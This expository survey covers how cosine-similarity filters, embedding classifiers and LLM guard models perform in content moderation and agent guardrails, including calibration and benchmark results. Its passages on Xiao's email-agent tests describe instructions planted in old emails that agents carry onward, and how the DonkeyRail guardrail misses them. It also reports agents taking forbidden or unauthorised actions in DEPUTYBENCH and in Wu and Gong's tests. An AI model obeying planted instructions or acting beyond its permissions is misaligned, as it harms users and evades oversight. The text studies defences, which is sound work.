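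Training can change what the cosine measures. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet further on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine with the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54. The overall score on general tasks fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but the score on search fell more, from 43.1 to 35.8.

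Deng found a similar trade-off. After training on scrambled sentences, three encoders reached AUROCs of 0.87–0.93 on new pairs of the same kind, but their scores on user questions fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. This is a serious loss for a general search engine. A moderator with one stable policy might accept it, since the filter only has to apply that policy's distinctions, but would have to retrain to add a rule.

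The other remedy is to let a model read both texts together instead of comparing their separate embeddings. Deng fitted a linear classifier to the internal state of 20 language models that had just read both sentences. The AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.96, and was about 0.90 or more for nine of the models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one reduced the AUROC to chance, so the classifier was using the relation between the two sentences. But reading the pair together is not enough by itself. One reranker (a model that scores a query and a document together) reached 0.94, while two others trained to judge the relevance of search results scored about 0.55.

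Large language models used as judges also need testing on small edits. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) asked models a question and then its negation. The models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, and those that often gave the same answer to both included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

### A valid threshold that flags everything

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) illustrates this conclusion in practice. Sinha used conformal prediction to set detection thresholds that catch 95% of answers that a source document doesn't support.

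A score combining cosine distance with two related measures caught 95.8% of unsupported answers taken from other questions and flagged no faithful answers. When ChatGPT had written the unsupported answers with subtle factual errors, cosine distance alone caught 94.5% of them, but it also flagged every faithful answer. The threshold met its target, but the filter was useless because even random scores would have flagged only about 95% of the faithful answers.

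The subtle errors were detectable without embeddings. When asked to judge the answers, GPT-4o mini flagged 7% of the faithful ones and caught 67% of the unsupported ones. To catch the same share of unsupported answers, the embedding method would have flagged about 78% of the faithful ones.

Changes in meaning sometimes come with changes in wording that cosine similarity can detect, though. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite passages of US federal regulations, either keeping or significantly changing their meaning. Ordinary cosine similarity to the original regulations separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.919. The changed versions often contained conspicuous new wording, such as fees set in "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances", which an encoder detects easily. When each method judged only the half of the cases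 where its confidence was highest, cosine still missed 25% of the changed passages it judged, compared with 1.4% for Kersting and colleagues' own method.

The third premise is therefore correct about what can happen, but how much it matters depends on how often violations and harmless messages share wording in live traffic. None of these test sets can show that frequency, because their authors chose the mix of messages.

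### Quotation and copied instructions

Harmless text resembles forbidden text most closely when it quotes forbidden text. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) takes the philosophers' distinction between using words and mentioning them, and applies it to people who repeat hateful language to oppose it. It cites earlier work in which comments that merely mentioned toxic phrases were a known source of false alarms, such as when someone reported deleting an abusive comment.

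Xiao measured the same problem in email agents. The DonkeyRail guardrail is meant to stop an agent from passing on instructions that an attacker planted in old emails. It scores each reply by its word overlap with the retrieved emails, not by cosine similarity.

Xiao tested whether a reply passed on an instruction by planting a harmless one that asked for a simple sum. A reply counted as passing it on if each of the next two agents in the chain did the sum on a new number. This label depends on what the later agents did, not on how similar the texts were.

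With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, 19 of 72 replies carried the instruction onward. At its default threshold of 0.5, the guardrail missed 8 of these 19 and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. All but two of the false alarms came from tasks in which the user had asked the agent to quote an email or reuse a template. Such tasks made up half of the legitimate set, so the false-alarm rate would be lower in a mailbox where people rarely make such requests.

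Xiao then raised the threshold until it produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies. On 192 new replies with different request templates and source formats, it produced 15 false alarms. It also caught only 1 of the 19 harmful replies. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the agent, no reply passed the instruction on, yet a threshold chosen the same way flagged 69 of 192 new legitimate replies.

These numbers don't apply directly to cosine filters. An encoder detects paraphrases better than word overlap does, so it might have missed fewer harmful replies. The false alarms would probably remain, because a reply that is mostly quotation will also have a high cosine similarity to its source.

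### A perfect AUROC on the wrong label

DonkeyRail achieved a near-perfect AUROC of 0.998 in its developers' test, but that test labelled replies by whether they contained a particular phrase, not by whether they affected another agent. Xiao proves that even a perfect AUROC on such a text-based label guarantees nothing about the AUROC on behaviour.

Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the text label is "yes" whenever the score is above 0.5. The AUROC on this label is exactly 1. Now suppose that the behaviour label agrees with the text label with probability a, whatever the score. A harmful case then comes from the upper half with probability a, and a harmless one comes from the lower half with probability a. The harmful case scores higher in two situations:

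- It comes from the upper half and the harmless case comes from the lower half. This has probability a².
- Both come from the same half, which has probability 2a(1 − a), and the harmful case happens to score higher, which it does half the time.

The AUROC on behaviour is therefore

a² + a(1 − a) = a

If the labels agree 80% of the time, it is 0.8. If they agree half the time, it is 0.5, and if they never agree, it is 0. The score and the text label are the same in all three cases, so a test that uses only the text label can't distinguish the cases.

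In the same construction, a curve fitted to the text label gives every score above 0.5 a probability of 100%, but the true probability of harmful behaviour at those scores is *a*. A moderation team can make this mistake if its reviewers mark a message as a violation because it contains a listed phrase. The resulting curve will be well calibrated for whether a message contains the phrase, but not necessarily for whether it violates the policy.

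Xiao's proof doesn't show that such labels always mislead. If the distribution of scores among positive cases is nearly the same under both labels, and likewise among negative cases, the two AUROCs must be close, because their difference can't exceed the sum of the two total variation distances. An operator can check whether the distributions are close by labelling one sample both ways.

When Xiao used the behaviour label, DonkeyRail separated the 19 harmful replies from the other 53 in the attack test with an AUROC of 0.716, and from legitimate replies with an AUROC of 0.644. The developers had used different texts, so the wrong label may not explain the whole drop from 0.998.

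### Facts that are missing from the text

Some violations have exactly the same text as permitted actions. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the request, the retrieved contact details and the proposed reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. Any fixed rule that uses only the text must give both cases in a pair the same answer. It therefore gets 64 of the 128 cases right, while a rule that also uses the policy gets all of them right.

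A calibrated filter would give each of these cases a 50% probability of violation. That probability is correct, and a better encoder or more labels could not improve it without additional inputs.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied more realistic cases. In one, a user asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a colleague. One of the files, "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to managers and human resources, but neither its name nor the request shows this. Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases that should lead to a violation and 60 safe ones, and ran five models on them. People reviewed all 600 results and found 304 violations.

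A content-only check searched the visible text for patterns such as sums of money and words about salaries. Of the 127 results it flagged, 122 were violations (96% precision), but it missed another 182 violations (40% recall). Of the results it let through, 38% were violations. A cosine filter might catch some violations that a list of patterns misses, but it would have the same difficulty with facts that appear nowhere in the text.

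About half of the results in this test were violations. If only 1% had been, about 19% of the check's flags would have been correct.

Wu and Gong's own system, Sentinel, looks up who the recipient is, who may see each document and which files the agent has already read. It caught 267 of the 304 violations with five false alarms, an accuracy of 93%. The test favoured Sentinel, because it had a complete record of the relevant facts and Wu and Gong had written its rules for the same eight kinds of violation as in the cases.

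### Inputs that would change the probability

Suppose an operator adds an input z to the cosine score s, such as whether the sender has permission. The old probability is the weighted average of the new ones:

P(violation | s) = Σ P(z | s) × P(violation | s, z)

In the opening example, 1,000 messages each had a cosine of 0.8 and a 10% probability of violation. Suppose 800 of them come from people with permission to discuss the subject, and that the violation rate is 1% among those 800 and 46% among the other 200. The average is still 10%, so a filter that uses only cosine and blocks messages above 20% would block none of them. If the filter also takes permission into account, it can block the 200, which include 92 of the 100 violations.

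An added input improves a prediction only if the probability of a violation changes with the input's value. If the new probabilities are accurate, the Brier score improves by the variance of the new probabilities around the old one. In Xiao's 64 pairs, adding the policy changes the probability from 50% for every pair to 0% for half of them and 100% for the other half, which lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.

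In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify four kinds of fact that can make the same action safe or unsafe. They wrote 300 pairs of cases that differ only in one such fact, and asked six language models whether to allow or block the action in each case. The table shows how much more often the models blocked the action in the unsafe case than in the safe one. A perfect judge would score 100.

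| Fact that changes | Increase in blocking, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An explicit rule permits or forbids the action | 84–95 |
| The action's effect, or a property of what it acts on | 49–95 |
| A record authorises the action, or doesn't | 38–69 |
| The purpose, audience or destination falls within what was agreed, or outside it | 31–47 |

The models were given all the facts, so the lower rows show that a judge can fail to use facts it has been given.

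For files and emails, the most valuable inputs in Wu and Gong's tests were the labels marking each document and contact as internal or external. Removing those labels cut Sentinel's recall on the designed violations from 100% to 40%, while removing the labels for each document's permitted audience cut it only to 90%. Recall also fell, to an average of 52%, when a random half of the people, documents and other entries were missing from the records.

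The purpose of a request matters for ordinary questions as well. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports that *CASE-Bench* pairs each of 450 questions with one safe and one unsafe context, and that 21 people judged every combination. Context made too little difference in only 4 of the 45 subject categories, which *Useless but Safe?* left out. In one of the four, people judged every question unsafe in any context. When a rule covers questions like these, the text alone can show a violation, and close resemblance to a known violation can be strong evidence. Systems that match copies of known violations depend on such rules.

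Context can also change the meaning of another input. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) combines images of a damaged and an undamaged lifting sling with requests to lift a load or to use the sling in a lesson without a load. A direct warning is needed only when the image shows damage and the request is to lift a load. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds for each kind of request can't capture this interaction. The calibration map needs a term for the combination of image and request, or a separate curve for each kind of request.

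Missing facts also need to be handled separately. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents company tasks, keeping the request fixed and changing only the records that determined permission. Six models completed 89.5% of the authorised tasks and took a forbidden action in 3.8% of the unauthorised ones. Changing irrelevant details such as names and identifiers, which would alter a cosine score, made almost no difference to the average result.

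On 27 of these tasks, Zhao and Lin also removed the deciding record. The agents then took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when a record explicitly denied permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions taken without the deciding record. In those tasks, permission depended on a complete running total or on each person's consent, which the agents could not establish from the remaining records. A filter that takes permission as an input should therefore treat "no record found" as a third value, with its own labelled cases and probability.

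## How similarity scores perform in content moderation beside trained classifiers

Adding facts about permission or purpose can help remedy a weak cosine score, and so can learning more from moderators' past decisions. A plain cosine filter uses those decisions only to pick its examples and thresholds, while other systems use them to train a classifier on the embedding or to fine-tune a whole language model. Systems that learn more from these decisions need more labels and usually take longer to update, but somebody is more likely to have checked their probabilities.

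### Cosine to fixed references

The Stable Diffusion checker, with its 17 stored concept vectors, is at the low end of this scale. Its separate thresholds account for the same cosine meaning different things for different concepts, but the checker can only catch concepts on its list. *DiffGuard* reports that all 17 vectors concern nudity, so a violent image doesn't trigger the checker.

TikTok's system for harmful trends looks similar, but its encoder was trained to distinguish types of risk. Liang and colleagues trained it on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels such as the name of a risk. Training pulled together the embeddings of videos with the same risk label and pushed apart those with different labels, even when the videos looked alike. The cosine between two of these embeddings therefore partly measures whether moderators would put the videos in the same category,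 which is much closer to a policy violation than general resemblance is.

To test the effect of the risk labels, they trained encoders in four ways on the same data and checked the 200 nearest results on four moderation tasks. With the method above, 82% of the results were relevant on average, compared with 80% for an encoder trained as an ordinary classifier. Two methods that ignore the labels, MoCo and CLIP, averaged 75% and 30%. So the labels helped, but the gain from them was much smaller than the gap between MoCo and CLIP.

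The live system also measures each seed video's precision. If a seed with a threshold of 0.8 retrieved 200 videos last week and 180 of them belonged to the harmful trend, its precision was 90%. Liang and colleagues assume that precision will be about the same in the next period, and keep the seed if it exceeds a set minimum. This amounts to local calibration, because it attaches an observed rate of violations to one seed and one threshold. It is cruder than a calibration curve because the 90% is an average over everything above the threshold. Nearly all the videos at 0.95 could be violations while only half of those at 0.81 are.

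Choosing seeds by their past precision also makes them look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 candidate seeds each have a true precision of 80%, and each has retrieved ten videos. About 107 of them will have a perfect record by luck. If a system kept only those seeds, their past precision would be 100%, but their expected precision on new videos would still be 80%. The problem shrinks as each seed retrieves more videos.

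### What the TikTok test leaves open

Liang and colleagues compared retrieval with a trained classifier on 25 trends, each containing 200 to 20,000 videos. For each video in a trend, they added 1 to 50 randomly chosen harmless videos. They used 5% of each trend's videos as seeds.

| System | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 0.853 | 0.350 | 0.405 |
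| Cosine to seeds, images only | 0.962 | 0.892 | 0.869 |
| Cosine to seeds, images and text | 0.996 | 0.955 | 0.945 |

The classifier had not been trained on these trends, whereas the retrieval system had between 10 and 1,000 examples of each. The result shows that examples help a lot when a new kind of harm appears, but not that cosine similarity is the best way to use them. A fairer comparison would have included a small classifier trained on the same embeddings with the same seeds.

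The random negatives also made the task easier. Most random videos have nothing to do with a given trend, so the test barely measures performance on harmless videos that resemble the trend, such as a news report about a dangerous challenge or a warning against it. A filter can have an AUROC of 0.995 and still rank violations no better than chance among messages on a forbidden subject, as in the earlier example. The test set also had a much higher share of violations than live traffic, which raises the area under the precision-recall curve.

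In live use, adding retrieval to the existing classifier increased the number of moderation actions by 10.32% without a significant change in "other key metrics". Liang and colleagues don't name those metrics, so it is unclear how many of the extra actions were correct. They also checked three trends of 120 to 225 videos by hand. Retrieval found 96% to 100% of the videos, and the classifier found about 1% to 2%. They don't explain how they established the full set of videos in each trend, and the recall figures are too high if some videos went unnoticed.

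The evidence on speed is more straightforward. The team could respond to a new trend within a day, while updating a classifier took five days on average, and the cost of handling trends fell by more than 80%.

### Votes by past cases

Lu and colleagues built a system at Xiaohongshu that gives every stored case its own threshold. A model called NoteCap first rewrites each post as structured text containing the main claim, the topic, the type of expression and quotations of the risky passages. An encoder embeds this text, and the system finds the 16 nearest of 40,000 past cases. Each of these whose cosine similarity to the post reaches its threshold counts as one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. If none does, the post goes to a human reviewer.

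On a balanced set of 2,000 posts, rewriting the content with NoteCap before embedding it raised precision for unsafe posts from 67% to 88% and recall from 65% to 85%, using the same encoder. Guessing would give 50%. Training NoteCap required 100,000 annotated posts, although the annotations recorded structure and evidence, not which posts broke the policy.

The system also lost little precision after the policy revision that changed a fifth of the labels. Averaged over four risk levels, its precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a fine-tuned language model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Lu and colleagues call the method training-free, but it still needs labels. If the revision affected all parts of the data evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 stored cases needed new ones. A model trained on the old labels is at a disadvantage against a library that contains the new ones, so the comparison may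 partly measure how up to date each system's labels were.

Lu and colleagues chose the thresholds using 5,000 validation posts, or one post for every eight thresholds, so many thresholds probably depend on very few nearby posts. The votes are also not probabilities. The tests measured precision and recall, not how often posts with, say, 12 votes out of 16 for "high-risk" deserve that label.

### Similarity as a way to find examples

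A system can also use similarity only to choose examples and leave the decision to another model. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen et al., 2024) describes such a system from Meta for moderating prompts to image generators. The system retrieves the two nearest safe prompts and the two nearest unsafe prompts from a library and gives them, with short explanations, to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B language model. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the system uses the model's probability for "unsafe" as the score.

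This design avoids some of the problems with raw cosine scores. The system uses the scores only to rank library items for a single prompt, so it doesn't matter whether unrelated texts score 0.1 or 0.7, or whether that baseline changes between prompts. The model can also detect when a prompt resembles an unsafe example in wording but not in meaning, which cosine similarity often fails to do.

The main benefit is quick adaptation. On the I2P++ prompt collection, which the model had not seen in training, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.229. Adding 1,691 examples from I2P++ and one other collection to the library raised it to 0.791 without retraining. In tests that included misspelled and otherwise disguised prompts, the average rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with 212 examples and to 0.677 with all 1,691.

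This may overstate how much the model learned about harm. All the safe prompts in I2P++ are captions from one collection of photographs, and the unsafe prompts come from elsewhere, so the new examples could have helped the model recognise a prompt's source as well as its content.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library. This changed the model's output on 99.5% of the prompts it had correctly classified as safe, but on only 12.3% of those it had correctly classified as unsafe. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. An operator can therefore ban something by adding an example of it, but will find it much harder to permit something the model already classifies as unsafe.

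In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, Class-RAG's average precision over the four risk levels fell from 79.5% to 66.0% after Xiaohongshu revised its policy. Chen and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a prompt is unsafe, but they evaluated only how well it ranks prompts.

### What lies close to a moderated post

Similarity can also find cases for people to judge. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) did this on the social network Bluesky. For each of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, they searched 40 million others for the most similar unlabelled post. They then judged these neighbours and 1,000 random posts themselves, using Bluesky's published definitions.

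Majumdar and colleagues found that 34.6% of the closest matches to moderated posts were unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. The odds of a violation were therefore about 19 times as high for the closest matches. This is good evidence that resemblance to moderated posts helps predict violations in real traffic. But resemblance is far from proof, since about two thirds of the closest matches among 40 million posts were harmless. One reason may be that some of the reference posts were themselves harmless, as the researchers judged only 83.7% of the posts labelled by Bluesky to be unsafe.

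The paper also tests whether past moderation decisions help a model that can read text and images. The model received ten moderated posts for each kind of violation and ten safe posts. The moderated posts were chosen in three ways: at random, as the most typical of each violation, or as the most similar to the post under review.

Typical examples worked best for most models. The most similar examples worked much worse because they made the models flag too many harmless posts. This seems to conflict with the results for Class-RAG, but Class-RAG retrieves similar safe examples as well as similar unsafe ones. On Bluesky, the similar examples were all moderated posts, and the safe examples came from organisations such as news outlets and universities. A harmless joke would therefore look much more like the unsafe examples than the safe ones.

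Even the typical examples worked no better than a written policy. On random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own service. Only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. The examples roughly tripled the cost of running the commercial models and made the open model Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower.

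### Why a classifier can use more of the embedding

A classifier trained on the whole embedding differs from a calibrated cosine in one respect. If all embeddings have length 1, the cosine between an input x and a reference r is the dot product r · x. This is a weighted sum of the input's entries, and the reference supplies the weights. Platt scaling turns it into

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a(r · x) + b)))

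Logistic regression on the whole embedding gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Platt scaling and logistic regression use the same formula, except that in Platt scaling the weights w must be a multiple of r. For an embedding with 384 entries, Platt scaling fits two numbers and logistic regression fits 385.

A trained classifier can separate messages that have the same cosine similarity to a rule, because it learns its own weights for the embedding's entries. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, one for the subject of a message and one for whether it encourages or opposes a forbidden act. The rule's text only names the subject, so its embedding is (1, 0). A message that encourages the act is at (0.8, 0.6), and a message that warns against it is at (0.8, −0.6). Both have a cosine of 0.8 with the rule, so every calibration curve gives them the same probability of violation. Logistic regression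 could learn the weights (0, 10), which give the first message a probability of 99.8% and the second 0.2%.

A weighted sum of hundreds of entries in a real embedding can approximate such a clear meaning, though no single entry has one. But training can't recover information the encoder has discarded, and a classifier trained on few labelled violations may learn accidental features of those cases.

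Bates and Gurevych (2023), in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, compared the two approaches on detecting insincere questions. They fine-tuned an encoder on 100 labelled questions, then added more in steps, up to 1,000. One system classified each new question by its three nearest labelled questions, and another applied logistic regression to the same embeddings. They measured average precision, which is much like the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100.

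| Training data | Three nearest questions | Logistic regression, same encoder | Logistic regression, encoder not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere questions very rare | 14.4 | 31.8 | 38.3 |
| Balanced | 29.5 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

Logistic regression was far better in both cases. Ties probably explain part of the gap, since a vote of three neighbours can produce only four different scores. When insincere questions were rare, fine-tuning the encoder on the first 100 examples made results worse, which suggests that an operator with few violations should not fine-tune it.

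Bates and Gurevych also combined the approaches by appending the nearest question's label and distance to each text before classifying it. With the fine-tuned encoder, this raised average precision from 31.8 to 38.4 when insincere questions were rare, but only from 52.8 to 53.4 with balanced data. With the encoder they had not fine-tuned, average precision rose only from 38.3 to 38.6 when insincere questions were rare, but from 52.2 to 54.2 with balanced data.

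### Two classifiers built on embeddings

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on embeddings from a small BGE encoder, using 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.984 and a method based on decision trees had 0.990, while a vote of the five nearest prompts had 0.969. Computing the embedding took about 35 milliseconds and logistic regression added less than 3, so using the classifier takes hardly longer than using cosine similarity, which also needs the embedding.

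These scores probably overstate how well all seven classifiers perform. The harmless prompts came from one collection and the harmful prompts from others, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the collection. The test prompts were also very unlike ordinary traffic, because about half of them were harmful.

Each classifier outputs a "harm probability", but Ahmed and colleagues evaluated precision, recall, AUROC and speed, not calibration. There are also reasons to doubt the probabilities. At the default cutoff of 0.25, the tree-based classifier's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of harmless prompts, yet the highest probability reported for 2,000 harmless test prompts was 0.027. These results can't both be true of the same prompts. The default cutoff also missed every prompt in one family of disguised harmful prompts because their probabilities were too low.

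*LionGuard 2* is a more realistic case because it is in use. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built it for the Singapore government to screen text in English, Chinese, Malay and, to some extent, Tamil. It feeds OpenAI embeddings into a small neural network, which outputs one probability that the text is unsafe and further probabilities for six kinds of harm at two levels of severity. The training set has only 26,207 texts, labelled by three language models chosen for their agreement with six human annotators.

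On a test of Singapore's colloquial English, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88.1%, compared with 69.6% for the best commercial service tested. The source of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, public English datasets alone gave 45.3%, and both together gave 81.5%.

The choice of encoder also had a large effect, but cosine scores were a poor predictor of which encoder would work best. Tan and colleagues used cosine to measure how closely each encoder aligned texts in different languages. The OpenAI encoder did no better on this measure than two of its rivals, and sometimes worse, yet it produced the best classifier. Tan and colleagues suggest that its longer embeddings, with 3,072 entries, capture finer distinctions. Embeddings can therefore contain useful information about violations that is not reflected in their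 cosine similarities.

LionGuard 2's probabilities have no published calibration test either, and in about 4% of cases its overall verdict conflicted with its verdicts for the separate harms. Some of these conflicts may be legitimate, because a text can be 60% likely to be unsafe without any one kind of harm being more likely than not. But a text that is 60% likely to be hateful can't be only 40% likely to be unsafe. Tan and colleagues mention calibrating the outputs jointly as future work.

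Trained classifiers still require someone to choose thresholds. Bluesky takes scores from a commercial image classifier and applies fixed cutoffs, such as 0.96 for self-harm and 0.90 for sexual activity. Majumdar and colleagues checked a random sample of posts and found that every post Bluesky's service had labelled was unsafe, but that it had labelled only 12% of the unsafe posts. The high cutoffs may partly explain this, although human moderators apply some of the labels and the sample contained few violations.

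### Probabilities from a language model

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to read a message and answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before answering, it computes a score z for every word or word fragment it could produce. The probability that the message is unsafe comes from two of these scores:

p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

A softmax converts the model's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" into probabilities. If the scores are 5 and 3, the probability of "unsafe" is 88%. Fine-tuning fits the model to labelled cases by minimising the log-loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. But a large model can learn to classify its training cases almost perfectly. Further training can then lower the loss just by making the probabilities more extreme, which leaves them overconfident on new cases.

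In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in the guard models of the time. They tested nine models on 12 benchmarks, some containing users' prompts and others language models' responses. Their ECE compares a model's confidence in its answer ("safe" or "unsafe") with how often the answer is right. The table gives the average ECE for four of the models, with the range across benchmarks in brackets.

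| Guard model | ECE on prompts | ECE on responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% (4.4–33.8%) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6–33.4%) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3%) |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0–68.1%) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1%) |
| MD-Judge | not tested | 11.4% (7.7–17.7%) |

WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses. WildGuard and both versions of Llama Guard gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. Models that classified well weren't always well calibrated. On a set of prompts designed to get around safety rules, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

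Some of the low ECE values are also weak evidence of good calibration. WildGuard's 4.4% came from SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only unsafe prompts, so a model that called every prompt unsafe with complete confidence would have an ECE of 0 there.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the models. Temperature scaling worked better for responses, and contextual calibration worked better for prompts. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T, fitted on labelled cases. With T = 2, log-odds of 4 become 2, and a probability of 98% becomes 88%. Contextual calibration measures how far a model leans towards "safe" or "unsafe" when the input has no content, and corrects for it. This needs no labels, so it is useful for a new policy, but it can't show how often content with a given score violates that policy.

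Fine-tuning for one definition of harm can also make a guard model worse at applying another. On random posts in the Bluesky tests, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.14 using its own categories and 0.24 using Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it derives from, scored 0.44 using Bluesky's policy.

### A guard that computes its probability from cosines

ResponseGuard is the closest any of these systems comes to turning cosine scores into calibrated probabilities of harm. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, designed it to check a chatbot's answer sentence by sentence while the user is reading it. A model with 2 billion parameters reads the request, the answer so far and any image, and produces one embedding h. The guard then computes the cosine between h and six reference vectors, two for safe answers and four for harmful ones. For each group it calculates

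z = log(average of e^(cosine / 0.2) over the group's reference vectors)

and the probability of harm is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_harmful − z_safe)))

If h has a cosine of 0.5 with every harmful vector and 0.1 with every safe one, the difference between the two z values is 0.4/0.2 = 2, so p is 88%. The average inside the logarithm gives most weight to the closest vector, so an answer can get a high probability even if it resembles only one kind of harm. Using an average instead of a sum also prevents the harmful group's larger number of vectors from raising p.

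Na's calculation is close to the Q16 classifier's softmax over cosines, whose output could not be justified as a probability of violation. The difference is that Na trained both the encoder and the six reference vectors on 123,093 labelled examples, so that the final probability would match the labels.

The guard's expected calibration error (ECE) is 4.3%, and temperature scaling, which fits one number, lowers it to 1.5%. Both values are much lower than those of the 2024 guard models, but the benchmarks differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Temperature scaling can't adapt the guard to traffic with a different base rate, because that requires adding a constant to the log-odds and temperature scaling only divides them.

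ResponseGuard classifies well for its size. Its average F1 score on harmful answers was 77.3%, compared with 76.6% for a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning first, and it was about 150 times faster. The reasoning guard did better on users' requests, with 78.7% against 75.9%, but the gap came mainly from two sets of cases with images.

Cosines can yield well-calibrated probabilities of harm, at least on benchmarks, if the embeddings and reference vectors are trained for that purpose. But this gives up the main convenience of a cosine filter, because a moderator can't read the six reference vectors as rules or examples, and adding a new rule would mean retraining the guard.

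### Labels, cost, speed and calibration

| Approach | Labels | Cost per item | Updating | Evidence of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to references | A few examples per trend, but 230 million labelled videos for the encoder of Liang and colleagues | One embedding and a search | Within a day at TikTok | Past precision of each seed, but no test of probabilities |
| Retrieved examples and a judge | 61,128 training prompts and a library of about 7,000 for Chen and colleagues | An embedding, a search and a language model | Minutes to hours for new examples | Ranking only |
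| Classifier on the embedding | About 26,000 texts for both Ahmed and colleagues and Tan and colleagues | Slightly more than one embedding | Under two minutes of training for LionGuard 2, plus labelling | No published test for either system |
| Guard model | 123,093 examples for Na | One pass through a language model, or many if it reasons first | Hours of fine-tuning, plus labelling | Average ECE of 11% to 29% in 2024, and 1.5% for ResponseGuard after scaling |

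Lu and colleagues ran three of these approaches on the same posts, but they left out classifiers on embeddings and didn't test calibration. The table therefore can't show which approach would give the best probabilities for a particular policy. The systems in the two middle rows may still give good probabilities, although evidence is lacking. Logistic regression often gives reasonable probabilities on data like its training set, and anyone with the original test data could quickly check either system's calibration.

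A cosine filter can start with a handful of examples, but an operator who wants probabilities from it also has to label calibration cases, which reduces its labelling advantage over a trained classifier. Checking one predicted probability for each of 20 rules took about 8,000 labelled cases in the earlier calculation, and LionGuard 2's whole training set was about three times that size. An operator with that many labels could train a classifier on the same embeddings and calibrate its output instead of the cosine. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter guard on the same kind of data. This took 16 hours on a powerful graphics processor, compared with one minute on an ordinary processor for the small classifier. The guard did slightly worse than the classifier on one of their two tests and 4 percentage points better on the other.

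Cosine similarity has its clearest advantage over a trained classifier in the first days of a new trend, when moderators have ten examples and can't wait for more. TikTok runs retrieval beside its classifier for this reason. The videos that moderators confirm or reject become labelled cases near the policy boundary, which random sampling rarely finds. The team can use them first to calibrate the seeds' scores and later to train the classifier, provided it records how it selected them.
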